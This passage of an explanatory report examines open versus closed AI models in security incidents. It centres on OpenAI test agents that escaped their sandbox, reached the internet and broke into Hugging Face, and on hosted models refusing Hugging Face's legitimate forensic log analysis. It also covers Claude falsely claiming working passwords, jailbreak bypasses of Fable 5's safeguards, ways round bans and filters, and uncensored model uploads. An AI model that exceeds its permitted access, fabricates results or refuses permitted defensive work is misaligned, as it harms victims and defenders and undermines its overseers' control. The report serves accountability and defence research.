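Hugging Face says a second advantage of running GLM-5.2 on its own machines was that no attacker data, including the credentials in it, left the company's systems. This can only be true of the work with GLM-5.2, since the team had sent attack material to hosted services before it switched. The company hasn't said whether those earlier requests contained working credentials.

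The advantage of using a private model depends partly on timing. The intruder already had the stolen credentials, so Hugging Face had to replace them whichever model it used, and an old password is useless to anyone who later finds it in a provider's records. Until a team has replaced every credential, though, each additional copy is a risk. Some information, such as customer records or the layout of an internal network, can't be replaced. A hospital that needs to analyse patient records after a break-in would therefore gain more from a private model than a company whose logs contain only passwords it is about to change.

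### What OpenAI knew, and when

OpenAI had evidence well before Hugging Face noticed anything. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet when it wasn't supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to agents taking the same hacking test that later led to the break-in, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

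A more serious warning came on 5 July, after an internal software service had failed the night before. Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and added restrictions. According to OpenAI, the leaders of incident response didn't realise at the time how significant the communication between agents was. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had reached the internet again by 8 July.

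| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Investigates an alert and lets the test continue | |
| 5 July | Finds an internal service compromised and takes it offline | |
| 7 July | Resumes hacking tests | |
| 11–13 July | Doesn't notice its agents breaking into Hugging Face | Cuts off the intruder on 13 July |
| 16 July | | Discloses the attack without knowing which model was behind it |
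| 17 July | Asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data | |
| 19 July | Receives an alert about unusual activity in its own systems | |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials in files its agents had stored | Confirms that it had already replaced two of them |
| 21 July | Discloses that its models were responsible | |
| 27 July | | Publishes its technical timeline |
| 26 August | Publishes its technical report | |

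According to OpenAI's report, the company read about the attack and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI's own agents had carried out the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists this contact under 16 July.

OpenAI kept the models' weights on its own machines and could watch and stop every agent using them, which is the most control closed access can give a developer. The agents regained internet access on 8 July, but OpenAI did not connect them with the attack until 12 days later, a week after Hugging Face's team had ended the intrusion. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

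OpenAI's control over the models helped it respond afterwards. It stopped the test on 20 July, had shut down nearly all work involving that family of internal models by 23 July, and halted training of the main model and its derivatives on 25 July. It also moved the weights to restricted storage, which would have achieved little if others had already downloaded them.

### How the two companies found the connection

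The first solid link came from the stolen credentials. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had kept in an account at another company, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in it had disclosed four days earlier. It added that its own investigation had turned up the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

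Neither company had established the source from its own records. Hugging Face had a detailed list of the intruder's actions, but it said in its disclosure that it didn't know which model had powered the attack. The server name pointed towards OpenAI, although it could also have meant that an outside attacker had broken into OpenAI first. OpenAI's report doesn't say when Hugging Face noticed the name. OpenAI could see that its agents had misbehaved, but when the alert of 19 July came in, it had no indication of a connection with Hugging Face.

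GLM-5.2 helped the investigators reconstruct what had happened, but they needed OpenAI's records to establish who was responsible. People arguing over refusals tend to overlook this advantage of closed access. If an unknown group had run a downloaded model on private machines, Hugging Face could have produced much the same timeline, but no developer would have had matching records.

The advantage depended on cooperation from OpenAI, which contacted Hugging Face and later contributed to its timeline. A company with more to hide could have replaced its credentials and said nothing. Independent access to the developer's records would reduce this dependence. OpenAI later let the research organisations METR and Redwood Research review its agents' behaviour.

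### Whether GLM-5.2 helped stop the attack

Many reports credited GLM-5.2 with stopping the intruder as well as analysing the logs. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) presented the model as having contained the attack, and CNA reported that Hugging Face had used it to "rein in" the agent.

Hugging Face itself has given some support for this. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* quotes Yacine Jernite, its head of machine learning, who told CNBC that the company used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack and was "able to contain it very quickly using this model". OpenAI's first statement could be read the same way. OpenAI (2026) wrote that Hugging Face had already begun "containment and forensic reconstruction with their own open-source models" when the two teams connected.

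The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel closely read OpenAI's report and the one by METR and Redwood, and found no evidence that open models had provided significant defence in real time. ChinaTalk concluded that GLM-5.2 was mostly used afterwards. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) likewise reports that the model was used after the security team had contained the intrusion.

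The order of events supports Patel. The team was already stopping the attack when it recovered the agents' logs, so GLM-5.2 can't have analysed those logs beforehand. The model may have examined Hugging Face's own logs earlier, but the disclosure doesn't describe this. The companies first made contact four days after the agents' last recorded action, so OpenAI's statement isn't good evidence about the hours in which Hugging Face cut the agents off.

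Jernite may have been using "contain" more broadly. After disconnecting an intruder, a team still has to replace stolen credentials and close any remaining way back in. GLM-5.2's list of stolen credentials would have helped with that, since the intruder could have used any overlooked credential to return. This would have contributed to the emergency response, but it is different from stopping an attack in progress.

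Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance later in July. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* quotes the announcement, which argued that defenders who can't run advanced AI on their own infrastructure are constrained just when speed matters most. The refusals support this argument for the log analysis, but not for the weekend of the attack, when Hugging Face lost time because nobody acted on the signals.

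### What the case shows about guardrails

Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its co-founder Clément Delangue went further, writing on X that all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions, "especially open ones".

The company's advice follows from what happened. A team that keeps a private model can continue working if a provider refuses to help, whether or not the provider is right to be cautious. Delangue's conclusion depends on what attackers would do with the same unrestricted models, which an account of one investigation can't show.

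The disclosure also said that the attacker was "bound by no usage policy", while guardrails blocked the defenders. At the time, Hugging Face thought the attacker might be using a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight model. In fact, the agents ran on closed models inside OpenAI, which had reduced the models' refusals in order to measure their hacking ability. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

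A criminal couldn't have rented that model in that condition, so the case isn't evidence that attackers get past the guardrails on public services or misuse open weights. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant quoted by CNA, argued that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers still have capable models puts defenders at a disadvantage. His argument is sound if attackers do have such models. The tests in which open models hardly ever refused offensive work are better evidence of that than this break-in.

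The case also can't show that open models are better at forensic work than closed ones, because Hugging Face compared a model that did the work with models that largely declined to. Nobody has published a test of Claude Opus on the same logs with its filters relaxed, and it might have done better than GLM-5.2.

Two companies with separate records, including one that had good reason to wish the attack hadn't happened, agree on the intrusion and its approximate dates. OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike to check its key findings. The evidence for the refusals, the hours saved and the quality of GLM-5.2's work is weaker because it comes almost entirely from Hugging Face, whose business depends on people sharing open models and which had signed the open letter defending them. Its account may still be accurate, especially as similar refusals also occur in controlled tests. But this is only one investigation,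 and a company without its own AI hardware could have met the same refusals without having GLM-5.2 as an alternative.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's advice to defenders

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), published on 27 July, was the first extended attempt to turn the incident into general advice. It grew out of a call between Hugging Face and hundreds of heads of corporate security, and Hugging Face's team reviewed the text. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* puts the number of contributors at nearly 700.

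Much of its advice concerns recognising an AI attacker. According to Help Net Security's summary, the agents at Hugging Face

- repeated actions that had already succeeded;
- followed brilliant technical moves with pointless commands;
- worked on many things at once and took inefficient routes that no person would choose;
- filled logs with invented text;
- left encryption keys where investigators could find them.

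The last habit helped the defenders considerably, because they needed a key to decode the hidden material. A more careful attacker wouldn't leave one. According to the post-mortem, these signs may change as models and harnesses improve, so their absence doesn't rule out an AI attacker.

The advice on recovery is more likely to last. The agents had scattered pieces of code from hacking exercises across Hugging Face's systems, and investigators had trouble telling these from rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that the team rebuilt any system it had doubts about, and that tearing down whole groups of machines was often the safest way to contain the attack. Writing for the security training organisation SANS, a co-author of the post-mortem advised, as a general rule, rebuilding from known-good copies rather than reconstructing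 an attack path that may be partly invented.

This advice makes the choice of model somewhat less important. A team that is going to rebuild a machine anyway doesn't need a perfect account of what the intruder did there, but it still needs to know which credentials to replace, whose data the intruder read and whether any damaged software reached customers. A model that finds most of the intruder's activity can help a lot with those questions, and rebuilding gives some protection against what the model misses, such as the ways back in that models often overlooked in SecRespond.

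The post-mortem recommends that organisations running their own agents name a person responsible for each one and decide in advance who may shut it down. OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let the test continue shows why these steps are needed. The post-mortem also groups its measures by whether a security team can complete them within a week, a month or a quarter, and warns that organisations may be liable for damage their agents do.

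Gadi Evron, who advises the Cloud Security Alliance on AI, said that defenders should prioritise access to models with cyber skills, "both commercial and open weight", according to Piracy Monitor's *First publicly documented fully autonomous attack by an AI model*. SANS separately advised treating hosted AI as a service that could fail during an incident, and keeping a vetted open-weight model in reserve. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also recommended that teams plan their forensic tools around possible refusals.

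Keeping a reserve model makes sense even for a team that prefers a closed one. Naming a second model in the incident plan and testing it on an old attack log costs little, but keeping the hardware ready costs much more. A small organisation might reasonably spend that money first on someone to answer alerts at weekends.

All of this advice came out within about two weeks of the attack, roughly a month before OpenAI's full report. The authors called their post-mortem "initial" and said they would revise it. Later reports give more weight to OpenAI's missed warnings, which Hugging Face's defenders couldn't have known about.

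### Corrections and the providers' responses

Hugging Face and OpenAI both corrected their early accounts. Hugging Face's timeline initially gave the impression that the agents had compromised Modal, a cloud company whose machines they used on the way. On 29 July Hugging Face revised it to say that Modal's own infrastructure was intact and that the agents had exploited a service that a Modal customer had left exposed. OpenAI had first described the more capable of its two models as "pre-release", which suggested a coming product, but explained on 28 July that it was an internal prototype. OpenAI also reported that the agents had used accounts at four other services.

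OpenAI responded to the defenders' problem by admitting Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme. It announced this on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended, so the programme could help with later repairs but not with the analysis that Anthropic's Claude models had refused. When CNA asked OpenAI whether its safeguards were hindering security work, the company pointed to that announcement. Anthropic didn't immediately respond.

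OpenAI's monitors now examine its agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and responders who receive a severe warning can end a test. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the warning is a false alarm. The company says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew the details of the attack when it made that estimate, so the estimate is weaker evidence than detecting a new attack would be. An alert would also have helped only if someone had then stopped the test, which OpenAI's staff had decided not to do in June.

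Hugging Face said it was passing its complaint about refusals to the providers. The later Claude Opus 5.5 still refused many requests for analysis, so any changes Anthropic made in response didn't solve the problem for every kind of defensive work. Shrenik Kothari, a financial analyst quoted by CNA, thought providers should keep their safeguards but give different users different levels of capability. Under that system, a team in Hugging Face's position would still need to get the provider's approval before the attack.

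## What providers and hosts have detected, stopped and withdrawn

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were eventually identified from OpenAI's records. Providers search the same kind of records for customers who misuse their models, and several publish what they find. No provider has such records for open-weight models run on private machines, so the evidence on those models is mostly about which altered models people can download.

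### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and describes roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

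The operators had told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software also divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, but the sustained activity eventually exposed the operators.

Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims where appropriate. It doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long the group had been at work. The bans probably came too late for some victims, because Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to compromised networks on to other teams, who wouldn't have needed Claude to keep using it.

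Claude's errors may also have hindered the group. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

### How providers notice misuse

Later cases came to light through both filters and outside tips. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes an investigation that began in May when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. In another case, the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner alerted Anthropic to a Russian-speaking user who was producing propaganda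 for a radio station in the Central African Republic.

OpenAI has also used evidence from outside its service. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) links some banned accounts to hacking groups that security companies were already tracking. In at least one case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages. OpenAI (2025) connected other accounts to Russian-speaking criminals who had posted evidence of their work on Telegram.

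Some users reveal covert operations by asking a model to edit their internal reports. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations. OpenAI concluded from these reports that Chinese law enforcement was running a large, sustained effort to suppress dissent. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another set of influence accounts whose users had ChatGPT polish their work reports. If these users had edited the same documents with a private model, no provider would have seen them.

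Detection can take weeks. In spring 2026, according to Anthropic, a French-speaking activist attacked European political organisations for a month using stolen API keys, the codes that give software access to a customer's account. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks, but one of their break-ins took only hours from first access to bulk data theft. Even a provider that notices within days may be too late to stop a theft that fast, though it may still protect later victims.

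Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they don't show how quickly it usually notices misuse. Outsiders can check only parts of Anthropic's account. All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed who was involved in the radio operation, and Microsoft had separately described a method that Russian spies used in another of the campaigns. Google also publishes threat reports, including a 2026 tracker of attempts to copy models through distillation.

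### What a ban achieves

Banned users often return. The operator of the virology platform regained access to Claude within days and was soon using new subscriptions under new identities. The scientists the platform served kept using Claude through intermediaries with zero-data-retention arrangements, under which no record is kept of what users send.

The largest case involved distillation. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba collected Claude's answers to train Alibaba's Qwen models. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. It has a commercial interest in stopping this copying, but the number also reflects badly on its own defences.

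OpenAI has had repeat offenders too. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes the return of an influence operation that probably originated in Russia. The operation was using ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models.

An attacker who is banned or refused can still turn to a weaker model. A researcher in a country where Claude isn't available spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked the work, so the researcher continued it with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design.

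The virology platform's developers also got around refusals by making it send sensitive biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic doesn't say whether those models had open weights. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) likewise reports that attackers may use different models for different parts of an operation. A refusal therefore achieves less when another capable model will accept the same request.

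Stolen keys also make it harder for a provider to know who is using its model, because the attacker's requests appear under the victim's name. Cancelling the key can interrupt the victim's own work. Both problems make accounts with special access valuable targets. One Russian-speaking group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed.

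Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in the period, apart from one distillation case. Stricter safeguards may be the reason, but only selected partners could use Mythos, and Fable 5 had been on general sale for only about two months by the end of August.

Even a short-lived ban can be worthwhile because the investigation behind it produces information that the provider can share. Anthropic shared its findings on the virology platform with other affected AI companies and with governments. It also warned Apple and Google about a network of dating apps in which more than 4,700 AI personas, run on Claude, had talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The apps' developers had designed them to hide some features during app-store review, so the stores might not have discovered this on their own.

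### Uncensored models on Hugging Face

A host can decide which models to distribute, but nobody can ban a person from running a model they have already downloaded. Hugging Face distributes many models that lack safeguards. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article by Stokel-Walker (2026) for the AI news site Transformer, reports that in July the platform hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "uncensored" or similar. Many were still there in November.

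Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. An uncensored model, one that never refuses, doesn't necessarily break these rules, because someone may want it for fiction, research or authorised security testing. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process simply "turns a model into an answering machine".

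In early October, Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name indicated it was for offensive cyber use. The same uploader still offered another altered version, which people could download after accepting some conditions. The uploader claimed that this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Models that other uploaders had advertised for attacks in their descriptions also remained on the site. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

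If the rule depends on what a model was designed for, an uploader can get around it by writing a blander description, without making the file any less useful to an attacker. A rule against all uncensored models would prevent this, but it would also take those models away from security teams that need them because hosted services refuse their requests.

Anyone who downloaded the removed model still has it and can upload it elsewhere. A determined criminal could also alter the original model. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts this but sees a difference between one criminal altering a model and a popular site distributing the result to everyone. I agree, because removing a page mainly stops people who don't know how to alter a model themselves.

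These altered models may be able to carry out real attacks. In September, according to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 12% of attempts on known browser flaws. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request after researchers removed its restrictions.

Such tests and counts don't show who has used the models in attacks. The evidence of actual harm is clearer for images. Transformer reported in June that Hugging Face hosted tools for making fake nude images of a former Trump cabinet official and other senior American politicians. There is much less public evidence about criminals or governments running open-weight language models, partly because victims usually can't tell which model an attacker used. In July, Hugging Face couldn't tell which model an intruder had used, even after recovering some of the intruder's logs.

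### Why the two records can't be compared by counting

The best-known figures for closed and open models count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| 832 | Accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 | How many people were behind them, and how many others escaped notice |
| More than 40 | Networks that OpenAI disrupted between February 2024 and October 2025 | How large each network was, and how many others escaped notice |
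| More than 6,500 | Altered models on Hugging Face in July 2026 | How many people used them, and for what |

Anthropic found the 832 accounts through automated safeguards and investigations by its staff. Better detection would raise the number even if misuse stayed the same. The Alibaba case also shows that one organisation can be behind thousands of accounts. On Hugging Face, one person can upload many versions of the same model, and a version may have thousands of users or none.

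The large number of recorded misuse cases involving Claude or ChatGPT is partly a result of providers looking for misuse. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 criminals use hosted closed models and another 1,000 use private copies of open models. If providers catch 30% of the first group, and police and victims identify the model in 1% of the other cases, the public record will show 300 criminals using closed models and 10 using open ones, although the true numbers are equal.

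Commercial hosts of open-weight models can monitor their customers too, so the largest gap in the record is private use. Even a provider with full access to its own logs sees only part of an operation. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 notes that the company can see only how people use Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes the company as "only one part of the world of AI".

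Threat reports are better evidence of what attackers do with AI than of which kind of access they prefer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the web summary of its October report, says that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster and weren't gaining new offensive abilities from its models. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing attacks in which software did much of the work for hours or days without supervision, but it still found familiar methods, such as using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched systems. Defenders can act on both findings without knowing which model an attacker used.

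Investigators could fill some of the gap by recording which model the attacker used whenever they seize a computer or recover the software that ran an attack. They would still miss the more careful attackers, but the record would depend less on what providers choose to publish.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In an emergency, the provider of a hosted model can add a filter, suspend accounts or shut down the model for everyone, as OpenAI did with the models behind the July intrusion. In June 2026, a government order led Anthropic to shut down its newest public model three days after releasing it.

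On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's trusted-access programme for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The risk-intelligence company RANE (2026) cites reports that Amazon shared its findings with the Trump administration and that the White House became concerned about China's access. RANE describes the bypass as a route to Mythos 5, but Anthropic says it exposed no ability specific to the Mythos models.

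At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered the company's foreign employees and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

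Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown at 12:25 the next morning, about seven hours after the order arrived. Advocates of closed access have this kind of speed in mind. But although the order was about foreigners, Americans also lost access, including security teams that were using Mythos 5 for defence.

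Most customers lost only the newest model, because they could still use Anthropic's other models. Anyone who had built a process around Fable 5 in its first three days would have had to switch to a weaker model over a weekend.

The order was the first American export control aimed at particular AI models instead of chips, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need nationality checks for users. Such checks might make the next suspension narrower, but would also require users to prove who they are.

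### The dispute over the order

Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It said that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop every leading developer from releasing new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

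Anthropic's main technical argument was that Fable 5 added little risk beyond that of other available models. In its tests, less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from attackers.

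The tests come from the company that wanted its product back, and they cover only what the Amazon researchers had demonstrated. The government may have worried that a similar bypass would expose more of the underlying model's abilities. Anthropic says no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but it expects that someone eventually will. A short suspension to check for a wider problem would have been easier to defend if the letter had explained the government's concern.

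In an open letter on 15 June, roughly 100 cybersecurity leaders called on the government to reverse the order, which they said had taken "the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. The signatories included Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and Joe Levy, the chief executive of the security company Sophos. They run or advise security teams, so their complaint about lost access deserves weight. They were less able to judge the risk, because the government hadn't published its reasons.

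Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown, which it cited as evidence that customers can't rely on American models. The company's shares rose 33%.

### How Fable 5 returned

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. A model with a few known customers was probably easier to restore than one open to the public. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that neither model still needed an export licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). This ended the controls after 18 days. Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, with cloud companies such as Amazon to follow.

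Before the government lifted the controls, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When the filter blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic acknowledges that the new filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and debugging. Anthropic had already launched Fable 5 with an unusually wide safety margin, deliberately setting its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless.

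About two weeks after Fable 5 returned with the stricter filter, Fable was one of the models that refused much of Hugging Face's log analysis. Nobody has shown that the new filter caused those refusals, but repairing a safeguard after one emergency can plausibly make a model less useful in the next.

Anthropic also requires customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get past the safeguards. This addresses the blind spot that the virology platform exploited. But if a company investigating a break-in submits stolen passwords, Anthropic would keep those for 30 days too.

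To make the next decision less improvised, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily other people can find it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first question. The scale could help a government decide whether to order a shutdown or ask for a better filter, but the two sides would still have to agree on the scores, and in June they evidently disagreed about what the bypass exposed.

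In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome of the standoff a "fragile truce". Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to new models and faster reports of serious jailbreaks. The government's influence also extended to OpenAI, which, DW reported, had been asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, people would have had three days to copy them before the order arrived, and both attackers and defenders could have kept using their copies afterwards.

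### Limits on Chinese open-weight models

Semafor reported that in July the White House was considering limits on access to open-weight models from China, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had promised to examine Chinese models for stolen intellectual property. The administration then accused Moonshot of copying American technology to build Kimi K3. According to The Next Web, it specifically accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions.

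The dates leave some doubt about that charge. Because of the suspension, Fable 5 had been publicly available for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. Distillation can come late in training, so the short period doesn't rule it out. Anthropic later reported that Moonshot had secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and used at least some of the answers for training. But most of those requests went to Opus models, so they are better evidence of distillation in general than of copying Fable.

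As of December 2026, it was still unconfirmed whether the administration had adopted any of the limits it considered in July. Altered copies of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were still available from Hugging Face, an American company, in mid-November, so no measure had removed all Chinese models from American hosts by then. The restrictions on Chinese companies' use of rented chips make new models harder to train but don't affect weights that are already public.

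A restriction could be aimed at the developer, the companies that distribute the model or the people who use it.

| Target | What a restriction could stop | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers | American payments to them and use of their hosted services | Weights they have already published |
| American hosts and cloud companies | Downloads and hosted use through those companies | Foreign hosts and existing copies |
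| American users | Use by organisations that obey the rule | Use by criminals and by people abroad |

Stopping American hosts would have the largest practical effect, because few people have the hardware to run the biggest models, such as Kimi K3. Casual attackers and small companies that want help with their security would both have to find a foreign service or use a smaller model. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group could rent AI chips elsewhere.

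The Next Web points out that Anthropic's complaint about the June order also applies here, since restricting one model takes it away from people who follow the rules while others can still get the capability. The comparison is fair on access, but it leaves out that Anthropic could repair Fable 5 for every user before bringing it back, which Moonshot can't do for Kimi K3.

A ban on use could also complicate incident response. If American companies had been forbidden to use Chinese models in July, Hugging Face's copy of GLM-5.2 would still have worked, but the security team would have needed legal advice before running it. An exemption for private use during an investigation would avoid this problem and give attackers nothing they don't already have.

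## Who can examine a model after an incident, and who answers for it

When the US government wanted Claude Fable 5 withdrawn, it knew to write to Anthropic. Outsiders can study that model's weights only with Anthropic's permission. Anyone can examine the weights of an open-weight model, but no company can comply with a request to withdraw it.

Accountability can mean that outsiders are able to check what happened, or that an identifiable person or company has to answer for it. Open weights mainly help with checking and closed access with finding someone responsible, but each leaves gaps.

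### The evidence each kind of access leaves

| Evidence | Open-weight model on a private machine | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone can get the published version, but perhaps not the attacker's altered copy | The developer has them |
| Prompts and logs | Only the user has them, if the user kept any | The provider usually has them |
| Harness and its settings | Whoever ran the agent | Whoever ran the agent |
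| Training data and methods | The developer, which usually doesn't publish them | The developer |

An investigator who has a model's weights can test what the model can do, but the weights don't show what it did on a particular day. Models generate text partly at random, and an agent's next step depends on the results of its earlier steps, so a second run soon departs from the first. Investigators can still use reruns to test a theory, for example that a certain instruction makes the model start scanning a network, but they need the logs to establish that someone gave it that instruction.

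With a closed model, the logs probably exist, but the company that holds them may be the one under investigation.

### What queries can't show

Outsiders who examine a closed model can usually only send it requests and read the answers, which auditors call black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares this with two deeper kinds of access. White-box access lets an auditor inspect the model's weights and internal activity, and train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers information about the system, such as its code, its training data, details of how people use it, and the developer's own test results.

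Queries can prove that a fault exists but can't prove that it doesn't. Suppose a model misbehaves once in every 10,000 runs. The chance that an auditor sees nothing wrong in 1,000 runs is

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.90$$

so a clean result would be likely even though the fault was there. A company that runs the model millions of times would meet the fault hundreds of times.

An auditor who can only query a system also can't study its parts separately. When a hosted model refuses to read an attack log, an outsider can't easily tell whether the weights or a separate filter caused the refusal, and the two need different repairs. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model why it acted as it did is unreliable, because models' explanations often don't match the reasoning that produced their answers.

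White-box access lets auditors look for faults more efficiently, and further training can reveal abilities that a model's refusals hide. White-box access can sometimes also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model flatters its users' political views. If the auditor finds no trace of the user's politics in the model's internal activity, that is stronger evidence against this kind of flattery than a large set of sample conversations. They acknowledge that methods for reading a model's internal activity are still imperfect.

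Open weights give everyone white-box access to a model, but not outside-the-box access. They also help people study closed models. Researchers first developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using open models, and attackers can do the same.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about how the actual system behaves. Such access works for any type of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper leaves open when auditors should get deeper access. A serious incident seems a good reason to grant it, since investigators then need to know why a system failed as well as how often.

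### Protecting secrets during an audit

Developers have two legitimate reasons for refusing auditors deeper access. An auditor could leak the weights, which would turn a closed model into an open one, or pass trade secrets to a competitor. But a company can also use these arguments to avoid embarrassment. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would "always be better methods" of checking a system than access to its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

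They describe three ways to reduce the risk:

- The developer can run an auditor's analysis on the real model without handing over the weights, much as Shevlane proposed. Auditors can first develop their tests on a mock version.
- Auditors can work at the developer's offices on secured machines. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities in person, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.
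- Contracts and laws can punish leaks and conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing.

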